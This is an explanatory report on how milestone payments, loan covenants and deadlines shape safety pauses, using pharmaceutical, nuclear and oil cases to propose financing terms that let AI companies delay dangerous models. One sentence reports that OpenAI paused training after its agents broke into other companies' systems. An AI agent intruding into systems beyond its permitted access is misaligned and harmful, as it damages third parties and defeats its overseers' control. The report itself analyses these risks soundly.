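In 2019, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion more for meeting ten milestones. Eight depended on the FDA clearing a robot for particular procedures by a fixed date, and two depended on sales. J&J paid for none of the milestones, and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders.

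The contract required J&J to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the eight FDA milestones, matching the effort it usually gave its "priority" devices. In setting that level of effort, J&J could consider ten factors, including "issues of efficacy and safety" and whether the product was subject to a clinical hold, recall or withdrawal. It also barred J&J from doing anything in order to avoid a milestone payment.

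The latest appeal ruling is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, issued on 12 January 2026. The courts treated the several causes of delay in the case very differently from one another.

Under one milestone, J&J would owe $100 million if the FDA cleared an Auris robot to destroy diseased lung tissue by a deadline. The robot needed a J&J catheter that the FDA hadn't yet approved for use in the lungs. In December 2018, a patient in J&J's study of the catheter died, and the FDA opened an investigation. Fortis argued that J&J should have promptly started a new study. J&J instead spent time trying to persuade the FDA that more trials were unnecessary, failed, and missed the deadline. The trial court still found J&J's efforts reasonable, because it was trying to reach the milestone and the contract let it consider the product's regulatory status and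 the FDA's guidance. The Supreme Court cited this as an example of the ten factors working properly.

This finding is encouraging for a company that delays over safety. But J&J was trying to avoid more testing, so the court did not have to decide whether a company may choose to run tests that its regulator hasn't asked for.

When J&J bought Auris, it was already developing a rival robot called Verb, and within days it made the two teams compete. Eight surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on both machines over 25 days, and more than 80 Auris staff stopped their normal work to prepare. Auris's robot won, but J&J then merged the two projects, even though its own forecast showed that this would add a year. When the chief executive asked why the combined project looked less valuable, the finance chief replied that it improved "when you consider what will also happen with" the milestone payments.

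J&J argued that the contest was partly an investigation of safety and efficacy, which the contract allowed it to consider. The court rejected this argument because J&J had known that the contest would hold the robot back and hadn't put its own priority robot through anything similar. J&J could choose between reasonable routes to a milestone, but it couldn't use the factors the contract let it consider to justify putting other business goals first.

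Each of the eight milestones specified 510(k) clearance, the FDA's route for devices similar to ones already on sale. After the deal closed, the FDA said that a new robot like Auris's would have to use a different route first. The trial court had decided that J&J owed the same effort on the new route, but the Supreme Court reversed this for the first milestone. The court reasoned that the parties could have foreseen the change and written a term to cover it, so it wouldn't write one for them. J&J still had to pursue the later milestones, because the robot could have used the 510(k) route after its first approval.

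Before the sale, J&J's chief executive told Auris that the lung milestone was so certain that the $100 million was in effect an upfront payment. J&J's deal team had learned of the death and the investigation ten days earlier, but J&J didn't tell Auris about either until after the deal closed. The court upheld a finding of fraud.

The trial court calculated damages from the chances of approval that the parties had estimated when they made the deal:

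| Milestones | Face value | Estimated chance | Trial court's award | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First surgical clearance | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | Nothing |
| Five later clearances | $750 million | 80% | $600 million | $600 million |
| Lung treatment (fraud) | $100 million | About 61%, implied by the award | $60.9 million | $60.9 million |

With interest, the final judgment came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis.

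The ruling on the FDA's change matters most for AI. A company that has publicly promised to pause can't easily claim that nobody foresaw a pause. If its investment contract sets a deadline and has no provision for safety delays, a Delaware court would probably enforce the deadline as written. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) passes on a law firm's advice to plan for even a remote chance that a regulator will change or abolish the approval that a milestone requires. AI companies could plan for a pause in the same way.

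The standard of effort set by the contract also matters. The court compared J&J's efforts with its treatment of another surgical robot, whose team had aggressive timelines and cash bonuses for quick FDA clearance. If an AI company promised an investor "priority" efforts to launch a model, a court might compare a careful launch with the company's fastest one.

### What a safety clause protects

The list of factors in the Auris contract is an explicit but partial safety exception. It let J&J miss the lung deadline without breaching its duty of effort. But it didn't extend the deadline, and Auris's shareholders recovered money for that milestone only because J&J had concealed the death.

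Drug licences often go further than the Auris and Celgene acquisition contracts and let a company stop work immediately if it believes a drug is harming patients. That protects the company from a claim that it gave up too soon, but its partner doesn't have to pay for a milestone the drug never reaches. Lenders have less reason to accept a safety exception, because they only get their money back with interest, while a licensing partner shares in the profits if a safer drug eventually succeeds. A lender will usually prefer to decide whether to grant a waiver when the problem arises.

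AI companies would need a different kind of clause, because a delay costs them money instead of saving it:

| Payment | Who controls the pace | Who loses if the target is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Celgene CVR | Bristol Myers, subject to the FDA | Former Celgene shareholders |
| Auris milestones | J&J, subject to the FDA | Former Auris shareholders |
| Google's conditional investment in Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic |

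Bristol Myers and J&J stood to save money by being late, so the sellers wanted a promise of effort to keep them from delaying. The danger with Anthropic is that it will rush, because it would lose money by being late. A clause like J&J's would stop an investor from suing over a pause, but it wouldn't make the investor bear the pause's cost. To do that, the contract would have to move the deadline or lower the target.

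### Do deadlines and money change safety decisions?

The best-known evidence on deadlines comes from the FDA. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the agency has aimed to decide on each application by a set date. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before those dates. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

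| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are wide because these problems are rare, so a handful of drugs could change the result. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that correcting them weakened the link. Carpenter's team accepted some corrections but stood by the conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall published a fuller analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

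Difficult applications may take longer to review, so that riskier drugs reach the deadline more often. But a later study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), found that approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in those surges had more harmful side effects afterwards. A drug's risks shouldn't depend on how close to a holiday its review finishes, so this pattern suggests that hurrying also causes some of the harm.

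These studies are about regulators, whose pay doesn't depend on approving a drug. If a deadline can affect their decisions, a deadline with billions of dollars at stake could well affect a company's. The liso-cel case is a counterexample. The FDA let its target date pass in November 2020 because it hadn't finished inspecting the plants, and nobody at the agency stood to gain or lose the $6.4 billion.

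In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein studied how companies decide whether to continue with a drug by following 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from phase 1 to phase 2. Their drugs had worse phase 2 results, and fewer went on to phase 3 or won approval. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one promising drug were reluctant to give it up, while managers with several could drop the weak ones.

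The pattern was stronger among young companies with plenty of cash, which complicates the case for a large reserve. Anthropic has enough money to pause, but that money doesn't give anyone a reason to pause. It also lets managers continue with a doubtful project without persuading anyone new to fund it.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about safety. Most of the weak drugs were probably not effective enough, rather than dangerous. Young companies may also have been less skilled at reading early results, in which case they would have chosen badly even without a motive to carry on. Still, a company that depends on one line of AI models has much the same reason to read ambiguous test results hopefully.

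### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Drug and AI companies both spend heavily before they know whether a product is safe enough to sell. Both take money that depends on later success, and a small company in either industry can run out of cash while it waits to learn whether its product is safe. Drug companies' contract problems largely apply to AI companies too, particularly fixed deadlines that hold whatever the reason for a delay.

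The biggest difference is that the FDA, not the drug company, decides whether a drug may be sold. Investors know from the start that it may refuse or take longer than expected, so they pay less. J&J and Auris put the chance of the first surgical clearance at 75%, so they could treat a $400 million promise as worth about $300 million. An investor in an AI company would have to guess how often the company will find its own model too dangerous, how long it will wait, and whether it will keep its word at all. Investors have almost no record from which to estimate any of these.

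A contract is also easier to write when an outsider decides whether to pause. A clinical hold has a date and comes from a regulator with no stake in the deal, so neither side can invent one to escape a payment. When an AI company orders its own pause, an investor may suspect that it was going to miss its sales target anyway. It is just as reasonable to suspect a company of declaring its model safe to avoid missing a deadline.

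A drug company that stops for safety doesn't usually lose its market to a rival that skipped the tests, because the rival has to satisfy the FDA too. A patent may also protect the drug from copies during the delay, although the delay uses up part of the patent's life. AI companies have no such protection, and a model delayed by six months may be out of date when it goes on sale.

Drug companies can choose to stop a trial before the FDA intervenes or to withdraw a drug that the FDA still allows. These choices are the closest match to an AI pause, and they also leave a company most exposed to a claim that it didn't try hard enough.

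In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two best models, the nearest thing AI has had to a clinical hold. But the order followed no established procedure, so no investor could have estimated its likelihood in advance. If Congress gave an agency the power to block dangerous models, as Amodei has proposed, investment contracts could name that agency's orders as the Auris contract named clinical holds. Until then, an AI company and its investors would have to choose some other outsider whose judgment they both accept.

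## How energy companies weigh shutdowns against debt and output targets

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been the outside regulator of America's nuclear plants since the 1970s. It keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. Banks that lend to energy companies have also had decades to decide what should happen when a plant stops earning money. Their contracts deal better with accidents than with precautionary shutdowns, because most of the protections apply only after something has broken or an authority has stepped in.

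### How energy projects repay their loans

The owners of a new power plant often put it in a separate company, which borrows most of the cost of building it. The lenders have a claim on the plant and its income but usually not on anything else the owners have, so they watch that income closely. Their main measure is the debt service cover ratio:

ratio = income after running costs ÷ loan payments due

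Both figures usually cover twelve months. A loan often sets two minimums for the ratio. If the ratio falls below the higher one, the owners can't take out any profit. If it falls below the lower one, the company has broken a covenant and the lenders can demand repayment.

A new plant also has to start on time. Its main customer may charge a penalty for each day of delay and may cancel the contract if the plant misses a final deadline. The owners usually pass the daily penalty on to the builder, up to a limit, so a builder who stops work to recheck a suspect weld may have to pay for the lost days.

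Oil companies often borrow against oil they haven't pumped yet. Their banks typically recalculate the loan limit twice a year, and a working well raises it more than an unfinished one. A company may also rent its drilling rig by the day, and it can lose its lease on the site if it hasn't drilled by a set date. If it stops drilling for safety, it therefore keeps paying for the idle rig and may later lose the lease or part of its credit.

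### What a shutdown does to the ratio

Suppose Ashmere, an invented gas-fired power plant, sells $9 million of electricity a month and spends $3 million on fuel and $1 million on everything else. That leaves $5 million a month, or $60 million a year. It owes its lenders $40 million a year, so the ratio of its cash after expenses to its debt payments is 1.5. The owners can take no profit if the ratio is below 1.3, and the lenders can demand repayment if it is below 1.1.

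While the plant is shut, its owner buys no fuel but still pays the other costs. Each month of shutdown therefore cuts the year's income by $6 million.

| Months shut | Income for the year | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $54 million | 1.35 | No effect on the loan |
| 2 | $48 million | 1.2 | The owners can take no profit |
| 3 | $42 million | 1.05 | Ashmere has broken its covenant |
| 4 | $36 million | 0.9 | Ashmere is $4 million short of its loan payments |
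| 7 | $18 million | 0.45 | Ashmere is $22 million short |

After three months Ashmere is in breach, although it still earns enough to make every loan payment that year.

Lenders usually require a plant to keep a reserve account, often holding six months of loan payments. Ashmere's $20 million reserve would cover its missing income until well into the seventh month. But money from a reserve isn't income, so it doesn't normally raise the ratio, and Ashmere would still need a waiver. Similarly, an AI company could pay its bills from a cash reserve, but that wouldn't cure a breach of a minimum-revenue covenant.

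Insurance can replace lost income, but usually only after physical damage and a waiting period of a month or two. The insurer will pay if Ashmere's turbine blows up, but will usually pay nothing if the engineers notice a strange vibration and stop the turbine before it breaks.

A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations while an event outside its control, such as a flood or a war, prevents it from meeting them. It can excuse missed deliveries and postpone a start-up deadline, but it rarely excuses a loan payment. An order from a regulator may count as such an event, unless the company's own violations led to it. A voluntary shutdown normally doesn't count, because the company chose it.

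Electricity contracts commonly allow some hours of planned maintenance each year and let the operator stop if running the plant would endanger people. Ashmere could use such a clause without breaching its contract, but the customer still wouldn't pay for electricity it didn't receive, so the ratio would fall just as far.

### Davis-Besse

In early 2001, the operators of the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles, the tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. If a crack went far enough round, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. That August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting the reactor down.

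According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the owners of all but two of the most vulnerable reactors planned to meet the deadline. One of the two was Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

FirstEnergy's staff estimated that an outage starting in January would last 45 days instead of 34. It would also cost more, mainly because the company would have to buy electricity to replace the plant's output, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006). The agreement gives no dollar figure, but in 2000 replacement power for a 42-day outage had cost $23 million, or about $550,000 a day. At that rate, the eleven extra days would have cost about $6 million, though winter prices could have raised that figure.

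That autumn, FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters arguing that the plant could safely run until March. The company claimed that its staff had inspected the entire lid in 1996, which was false. Dried boric acid from the cooling water covered parts of the lid, and the camera couldn't reach the top. When an NRC inspector later reviewed the company's videotapes, he could confirm only 28 of the 69 nozzles as free of leaks in 1996, and only five in 2000.

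The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of December. They had good reason to suspect a leak, since all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. But officials believed they needed proof of a leak at Davis-Besse, which they could get only by shutting the plant down.

At the end of November, after the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order, the company offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February. Until then, it would run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted, although one of its officials thought the measures were "window dressing". The operator turned out to have other duties.

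The NRC estimated that the seven extra weeks added about a 1-in-200,000 chance of damage to the reactor core. GAO's consultants thought this estimate was too low because it left out corrosion. GAO also said the risk was above the level the NRC normally accepted, but the NRC denied this (NRC, 2004).

In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the reactor's six-inch steel lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the water. It wasn't designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months. FirstEnergy couldn't restart the plant for two years.

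| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Eleven extra days for an outage starting in January | Roughly $6 million |
| A whole routine refuelling outage | About $60 million |
| The two-year shutdown, including $348 million for replacement power | About $640 million |
| Settlement with the Department of Justice | $28 million |
| Fine from the NRC | $5.45 million |

The settlement included a penalty to reflect the revenue FirstEnergy gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The fine was the largest the NRC had ever imposed (NRC, 2006).

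Most of FirstEnergy's $640 million loss came from years of poor cleaning and inspection, not from the delay that saved it $6 million. NRC inspectors thought the lid had been corroding for at least four years, so a shutdown on 31 December would have uncovered nearly the same hole and required nearly the same repairs. The delay did use up seven weeks of whatever time remained before the lid would have failed. Better cleaning and inspection were the cheapest ways to avoid a shutdown, and FirstEnergy had passed them up before anyone argued about a date. After the 1996 inspection, an engineer suggested cutting doors so that staff could reach the whole lid, but the company never did it.

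The company's insurance didn't settle who would pay, either. Insurers are generally more willing to pay for sudden damage than for years of neglect. FirstEnergy went to arbitration with its nuclear insurer and commissioned an analysis for the case, which concluded that the hole could have formed within weeks. The NRC observed that this was much faster than the company's earlier reports had said.

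### Whether money decided the date

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay in shutting down Davis-Besse was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of the whole commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He replied that the agency's experts had unanimously seen no significant safety concern about running the plant until February, and that the cracks were within the range they had predicted. GAO found no records that supported or refuted a financial motive.

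Meserve was right about the cracks, but the greater danger came from corrosion, which the experts hadn't considered. Their agreement therefore shows that they acted in good faith, but not that the plant was safe.

FirstEnergy's own motive is clearer. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the conviction of one of its engineering managers for false statements and concealment. The court wrote that the company wanted to keep the plant running because of the cost of stopping early (opinion reproduced in NRC, 2010).

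Cost didn't force that choice, though. Another company, Dominion, faced the same request and voluntarily shut two reactors before the deadline, according to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical report from July 2002.

FirstEnergy could also have afforded to stop. The Vindicator reported that its Davis-Besse plant was shut for most of 2002, which cost shareholders 47 cents a share, but that the company's earnings fell by only 2.7%. FirstEnergy had other plants, whereas Ashmere has only one and would have broken its loan covenant by May after a shutdown in mid-February.

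### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget.

The presidential commission on the spill reported in 2011 that many of the decisions that raised the risk had saved BP and its contractors time and money, "whether purposeful or not". Its chief counsel had said two months earlier that investigators had found no case of someone consciously choosing money over safety. A joint investigation by the Coast Guard and the Interior Department was harsher and listed BP's cost- and time-saving decisions among the contributing causes. Neither inquiry blamed pressure from lenders.

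The commission's two findings are consistent, because a crew that is running late can take several shortcuts that each look reasonable without anyone assessing the combined risk. Similarly, an auditor who searches an AI company's records for a memo about trading safety for revenue may find nothing, even if the schedule has influenced every decision.

### What happens to indebted companies

Measuring how often debt makes companies hurry requires more than single cases. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2017) examines an unusual period, starting in late 2014, when hurrying to finish a shale well was clearly a mistake. Oil for later delivery sold for more than oil for immediate delivery. In February 2015, oil for delivery in six months sold for 11% more. Because a shale well produces most in its first month, waiting one month to complete a half-finished well would have made it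 about 5% more valuable.

The study covers 3,557 wells. It compares companies with different amounts of debt within the same six-mile squares of land, before and during this period. The most indebted fifth of companies started production about a month earlier than the others, which cost them about $124,000 a well.

Companies with heavy debt hurried most to complete wells just before their banks were due to renegotiate their loans. They completed 145% more wells in the month before a renegotiation than in the month after, compared with 63% more for companies with little debt. They were likely trying to impress their banks, which lend more against a working well. A shortage of cash doesn't explain the rush, because finishing a well cost about $3.5 million and brought in at most $350,000 a month. Similarly, Rigsby (2020) found that companies whose credit depended on their oil reserves got about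 9% more oil from each well, perhaps because they chose wells that would protect their credit.

Both studies measured timing and output, so they show that debt can distort a schedule but not that it causes accidents. The best evidence on harm to people covers many industries. Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) used a government survey of injuries at individual workplaces and found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after it lost cash, and fell after it gained cash. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), compared each workplace with itself over time, which rules out the explanation that dangerous workplaces tend to belong to indebted companies. The effect of losing cash was greater at companies with more debt.

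Wardlaw's explanation, in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, is that companies short of cash often pay their lenders "at the expense of softer claims", whose value is harder to measure or takes longer to appear. Saving money this way may hurt even shareholders, since the study also found that a company's value fell substantially as its injury rate rose.

Lenders can also make workplaces more dangerous. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports more injuries and illnesses after companies broke loan covenants, and attributes the increase to lenders' pressure to cut costs. Earlier research found that profits rose after such breaches, so some of the gain lenders bring about may come from cost cuts that harm workers.

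### Evidence that points the other way

Debt can also make managers more cautious. Gilje (2015) found that companies reduced the risk of their investments as they approached financial distress, especially if their bank loans had tight covenants. Gilje studied financial risk, the chance that a project would lose money, so a company that avoided speculative projects could well still skimp on maintenance.

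Nuclear plants provide the most encouraging result. After states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies that depended on what they earned from selling power. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the unsold ones, before and after the sales. The sold reactors produced more electricity under their new owners, and their safety didn't get worse and, on some measures, improved.

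One likely reason is that faults that endanger a reactor also tend to shut it down. An owner that earns nothing while the plant is down can therefore increase revenue by maintaining it better.

But studies like this have to rely on fairly common events, such as fires and unplanned shutdowns, because major accidents are too rare to compare. This is a weakness because a plant can run steadily for years while a much worse problem grows, as happened at Davis-Besse. From April 2000 until workers found the hole, the NRC gave the plant its best safety rating in every category.

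*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022), by Charles, Johnson and colleagues, examines how safety at American metal mines changed with world prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. When a mine gained cash without a stronger reason to produce, injuries fell, but this effect was generally smaller than the effect of the incentive to produce more.

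### Which conditions AI companies share

Anthropic currently resembles a mine when prices are high. It isn't short of cash, so the link between debt and injuries is a poor guide to how it will behave. But it stands to gain a great deal from each new model, and the mining study suggests that a large cash reserve may not remove the temptation to keep going. OpenAI has the same temptation and less cash, so it faces both kinds of pressure.

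Both companies also have reason to hurry before investors value them, because a working well or a released model is easier to value than an unfinished one. If an AI company behaved like the indebted drillers, its testing periods would be shortest just before funding rounds.

AI companies have only part of the incentive that probably helped the nuclear plants. A developer loses sales if its model often fails or deletes customers' files, so it has a commercial reason to fix those problems. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon may still work perfectly for every other customer, and that danger does not interrupt revenue until someone uses the model that way.

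An AI developer would also bear less of the loss than a nuclear operator. American law limits what a nuclear operator would have to pay after a major accident, but FirstEnergy lost $640 million without one because it couldn't run a reactor with a hole in its lid. An AI company that narrowly avoids a catastrophe can usually keep selling the same model, unless it chooses to withdraw it or the government intervenes. Most of the people harmed in a catastrophe would be neither its shareholders nor its customers.

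An AI model can become outdated while its release is delayed, a risk FirstEnergy didn't face with electricity while Davis-Besse was shut down. FirstEnergy also kept its customers supplied by buying power from other companies, but Anthropic would be unlikely to buy a rival's model to serve its customers.

AI companies have no equivalent of the NRC or the FDA. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised would have regular access, as the NRC's inspectors do, but they couldn't stop a release. Even the NRC hardly ever uses its power to order shutdowns. In the 28 years to 2004, it ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control-room staff asleep on duty.

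Davis-Besse also shows how such a power can fail when an inspector depends on the company for information. The NRC began by asking FirstEnergy to justify running past December. By November, its officials thought they had to prove that the plant was leaking. An AI evaluator could end up in a similar position, because proving a model is dangerous may take months of tests, and the company may refuse to wait. The evaluator's job would be much easier if the company had agreed beforehand to hold the model back until the tests were finished.

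## Financing terms that leave room to pause

A company should ask for these terms while investors are competing to buy its shares, because it will have much less to bargain with once it has found that one of its models is dangerous. The law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes that competition and how it is changing the economics of AI deals and who controls the companies.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that boards check who has the authority to pause, whether the company has the money to sustain a pause, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. Financing terms can provide that money and protect the authority to pause.

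No AI company is publicly known to have a safety exception. One could still be hidden in the blacked-out text, since Amazon's redactions in the OpenAI deal cover even what counts as a material breach, as GeekWire notes. Several companies have partial versions of the other terms:

| Term | Nearest known example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones not based on sales | Amazon's capacity milestones for Anthropic; SoftBank's dated payments to OpenAI | Stopping training could still delay the capacity milestones |
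| Cash reserve | Anthropic's cash, about $131 billion even before its listing | Anthropic can spend it on anything |
| Flexible computing contract | Anthropic's right to leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice | It covers one supplier |
| Limits on investors' votes | Anthropic's non-voting shares; OpenAI's safety committee | Investors can still withhold money |
| Advance disclosure | Anthropic's prospectus | It doesn't say how long a pause could last |

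### A safety exception that stops the clock

For a safety exception to move a milestone's deadline, the contract has to define which pauses qualify, who confirms them and what happens to the money in the meantime. This is one way to write it:

> 1. If Larkfield delays or withdraws a model because it has crossed a danger threshold in Schedule A, every revenue deadline moves back by the length of the pause, up to six months in total.
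> 2. The pause counts only if the evaluator named in Schedule B confirms the result in writing within 30 days. Neither side can change the schedules alone.
> 3. The investor pays a quarter of the instalment on the original payment date and receives a quarter of the shares. It pays the rest if Larkfield meets the target by the new deadline.
> 4. The investor may not treat the pause as a breach of any other promise.

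Schedule A matters because the company could widen its own exception after signing if the clause simply referred to a policy the company can revise. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times since 2023, and the 2026 version calls itself a "living document".

Suppose Larkfield has grown to a thousand times its earlier size. It takes in $10 billion a month, spends $12 billion a month, and has $10 billion in cash. An investor will pay it $20 billion at the end of month four if its run-rate revenue has reached $150 billion by then. Larkfield expects a new model to get it there within four months of launch. At the start of month one, tests show that the model has crossed a threshold, and Larkfield holds it back for six months.

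| End of month | Event | Cash without the clause | Cash with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluator confirms the result | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| 4 | Original deadline | $2 billion | $7 billion, including $5 billion from the investor |
| 5 | The pause continues | Nothing | $5 billion |
| 6 | The pause ends and the model goes on sale | | $3 billion |
| 10 | New deadline; Larkfield meets the target | | $16.25 billion, including the other $15 billion |

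The last row assumes that monthly revenue rises evenly to $12.5 billion over the four months after launch. Without the early payment in paragraph 3, Larkfield would still have a right to the $20 billion but would run out of cash a month before the pause ended.

The investor bears the cost of this protection because it has agreed to buy shares at a fixed price. If the delay cuts Larkfield's value by 5.5%, the estimate for a pure six-month delay at Anthropic, the investor will overpay by about $1.1 billion. If customers leave and the value falls by 29%, the overpayment will be $5.8 billion. The investor will probably ask for a lower price, and existing shareholders may object because their stakes would shrink.

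### Could a company fake a pause?

Suppose instead that Larkfield launches the model on time and it is safe, but few customers want it. By month three, managers know they will miss the target. They run more tests, find an alarming result and withdraw the model. If the pause qualifies, they get up to six more months to reach the target, $5 billion they would otherwise have lost, and praise for being careful. They may not have to lie, because people who would benefit from a delay are likely to find an ambiguous result more worrying.

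The main reason for an investor to refuse a safety exception is that the company could falsely claim a pause was for safety. This is also a safety problem, since a few false claims would make investors and the public doubt real safety pauses.

Requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the danger makes it harder for Larkfield to invent one. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so at least one company is willing to give outsiders regular access. But Larkfield could still discover that a model had crossed a threshold and keep quiet until it needed an excuse. To prevent that, the contract can have the evaluator test every major model on fixed dates and report to both sides. The evaluator's fee must not depend on the result, and neither side should be able to replace the evaluator during a dispute.

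The evaluator may also not reach a conclusion within 30 days. If the contract treats an unclear result as no pause, it puts the burden of proof on the safety team, as the NRC did to its own staff at Davis-Besse. If it treats an unclear result as a full pause, cheating becomes easier. A reasonable compromise would be to extend the deadline by 60 days, without any early payment, while the evaluator finishes its work.

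Fixing the thresholds at signing prevents managers from waiting to see the sales figures before deciding which dangers count. But nobody can list every danger in advance. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 because its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a list limited to biological weapons would have missed that. Adding "any other severe danger" would cover it but would also allow almost any excuse. The contract could instead give a shorter extension for unlisted dangers.

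The six-month cap limits how much an investor can lose to a false pause, but a real danger may take longer to fix. If Larkfield needed nine months to fix one, its deadline would fall at the end of month ten, only a month after launch. Larkfield would probably miss the target, and its safety team would feel pressure from month six onwards.

The contract can also forbid Larkfield from selling the model or using it internally while the clock is stopped. That makes faking a pause expensive for a company with a good model, but it hardly deters a company whose model nobody wants, which is the one most likely to cheat. The investor could sue to recover the early payment if it later found proof of fraud, but such a suit can be slow, as the Celgene case shows.

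Investors have to weigh the risk of false pauses against the risk that the company won't pause when a model is dangerous. Without a safety exception, Larkfield has a $20 billion incentive to call a dangerous model safe. If a six-month delay costs shareholders 5.5% of the company's value, a genuine pause is worthwhile for them when it lowers the chance of an accident that would make the shares worthless by at least 5.5 percentage points. If half of all pauses were false and cost as much, the genuine ones would have to lower that chance by 11 points. Many investors would estimate a smaller risk than that and want to be paid for agreeing to the exception. Their calculations would also leave out the harm to everyone else.

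### Milestones that don't depend on the newest model

An investor can avoid much of this argument by choosing a different milestone.

| What releases the money | Effect of a pause | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | None | The investor pays even if the business is failing |
| Revenue from all models | Small for a delay, large for a withdrawal | The company offers steep discounts to bring sales forward |
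| Computing capacity | Small unless training stops | The company accepts chips it has no safe use for |
| Completion of agreed safety tests | None, as long as the tests continue | The company chooses easy tests or rushes them |

A payment tied to a safety milestone should be due when the tests are finished, whatever the results. If it were due only after a pass, it would reward the company for calling a model safe.

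Many investors will object that sales are the best evidence that a company deserves more money. They could tie only half of the instalment to sales. If Larkfield received $10 billion on a fixed date in month four and the other $10 billion for reaching its revenue target, it would end the six-month pause with $8 billion in cash. That is more than the safety exception would leave it, and nobody would have to decide whether the pause was genuine. But the investors couldn't withhold the first $10 billion if sales collapsed for reasons unrelated to a pause.

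### A reserve for a chosen length of pause

Sharma would have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, including the computing bills, promises to customers, cash, financial forecasts and staff pay. He treats 90 days as a stress test rather than a universal standard. For the larger Larkfield, the runway formula gives these reserves:

| What happens | 90 days | Six months |
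|---|---|---|
| Next model delayed, old ones sell as before | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Half of revenue lost | $21 billion | $42 billion |
| All revenue lost | $36 billion | $72 billion |

Larkfield's $10 billion would therefore cover a 90-day delay but not a six-month one.

Idle cash is expensive. If investors expect a 12% return and the cash earns 4%, each $10 billion costs them about $800 million a year in forgone returns. Shareholders who want faster growth and managers who would rather buy chips will object. A standby loan may be cheaper, but banks often reserve the right not to lend if the borrower's business has deteriorated. The loan agreement would have to state that a qualifying pause doesn't count as deterioration.

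Managers could also spend the reserve on ordinary losses. To prevent this, the company can keep it in a separate account and allow withdrawals only for a pause that the evaluator has confirmed. Existing lenders must agree not to seize the account, and any minimum-revenue covenant still needs its own exception. Executives who earn a bonus for launching by December will still want to launch by then, however much money is in the account.

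### Computing contracts that can bend

Larkfield now owes $7 billion a month for computing. If its contract let it use and pay for a quarter less during a qualifying pause, it would save $10.5 billion over six months. That is most of the $12 billion it would lose if it only delayed its next model. To make up the supplier's lost revenue, Larkfield could extend the contract by six weeks at the full rate.

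The supplier will object because it has its own loans to repay in the meantime. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst interviewed by Morningstar, points out that some financing deals use chips as collateral even though chips lose value. The supplier would get its money later, for older chips. It may reasonably charge a fee for taking that risk, and its lenders would have to agree to the delay.

Postponing capacity costs less before it is built. Rolfes distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power, permits and working chips, and he asked how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was already under construction. A negotiator should ask the same question and seek the right to defer whatever suppliers haven't started to build.

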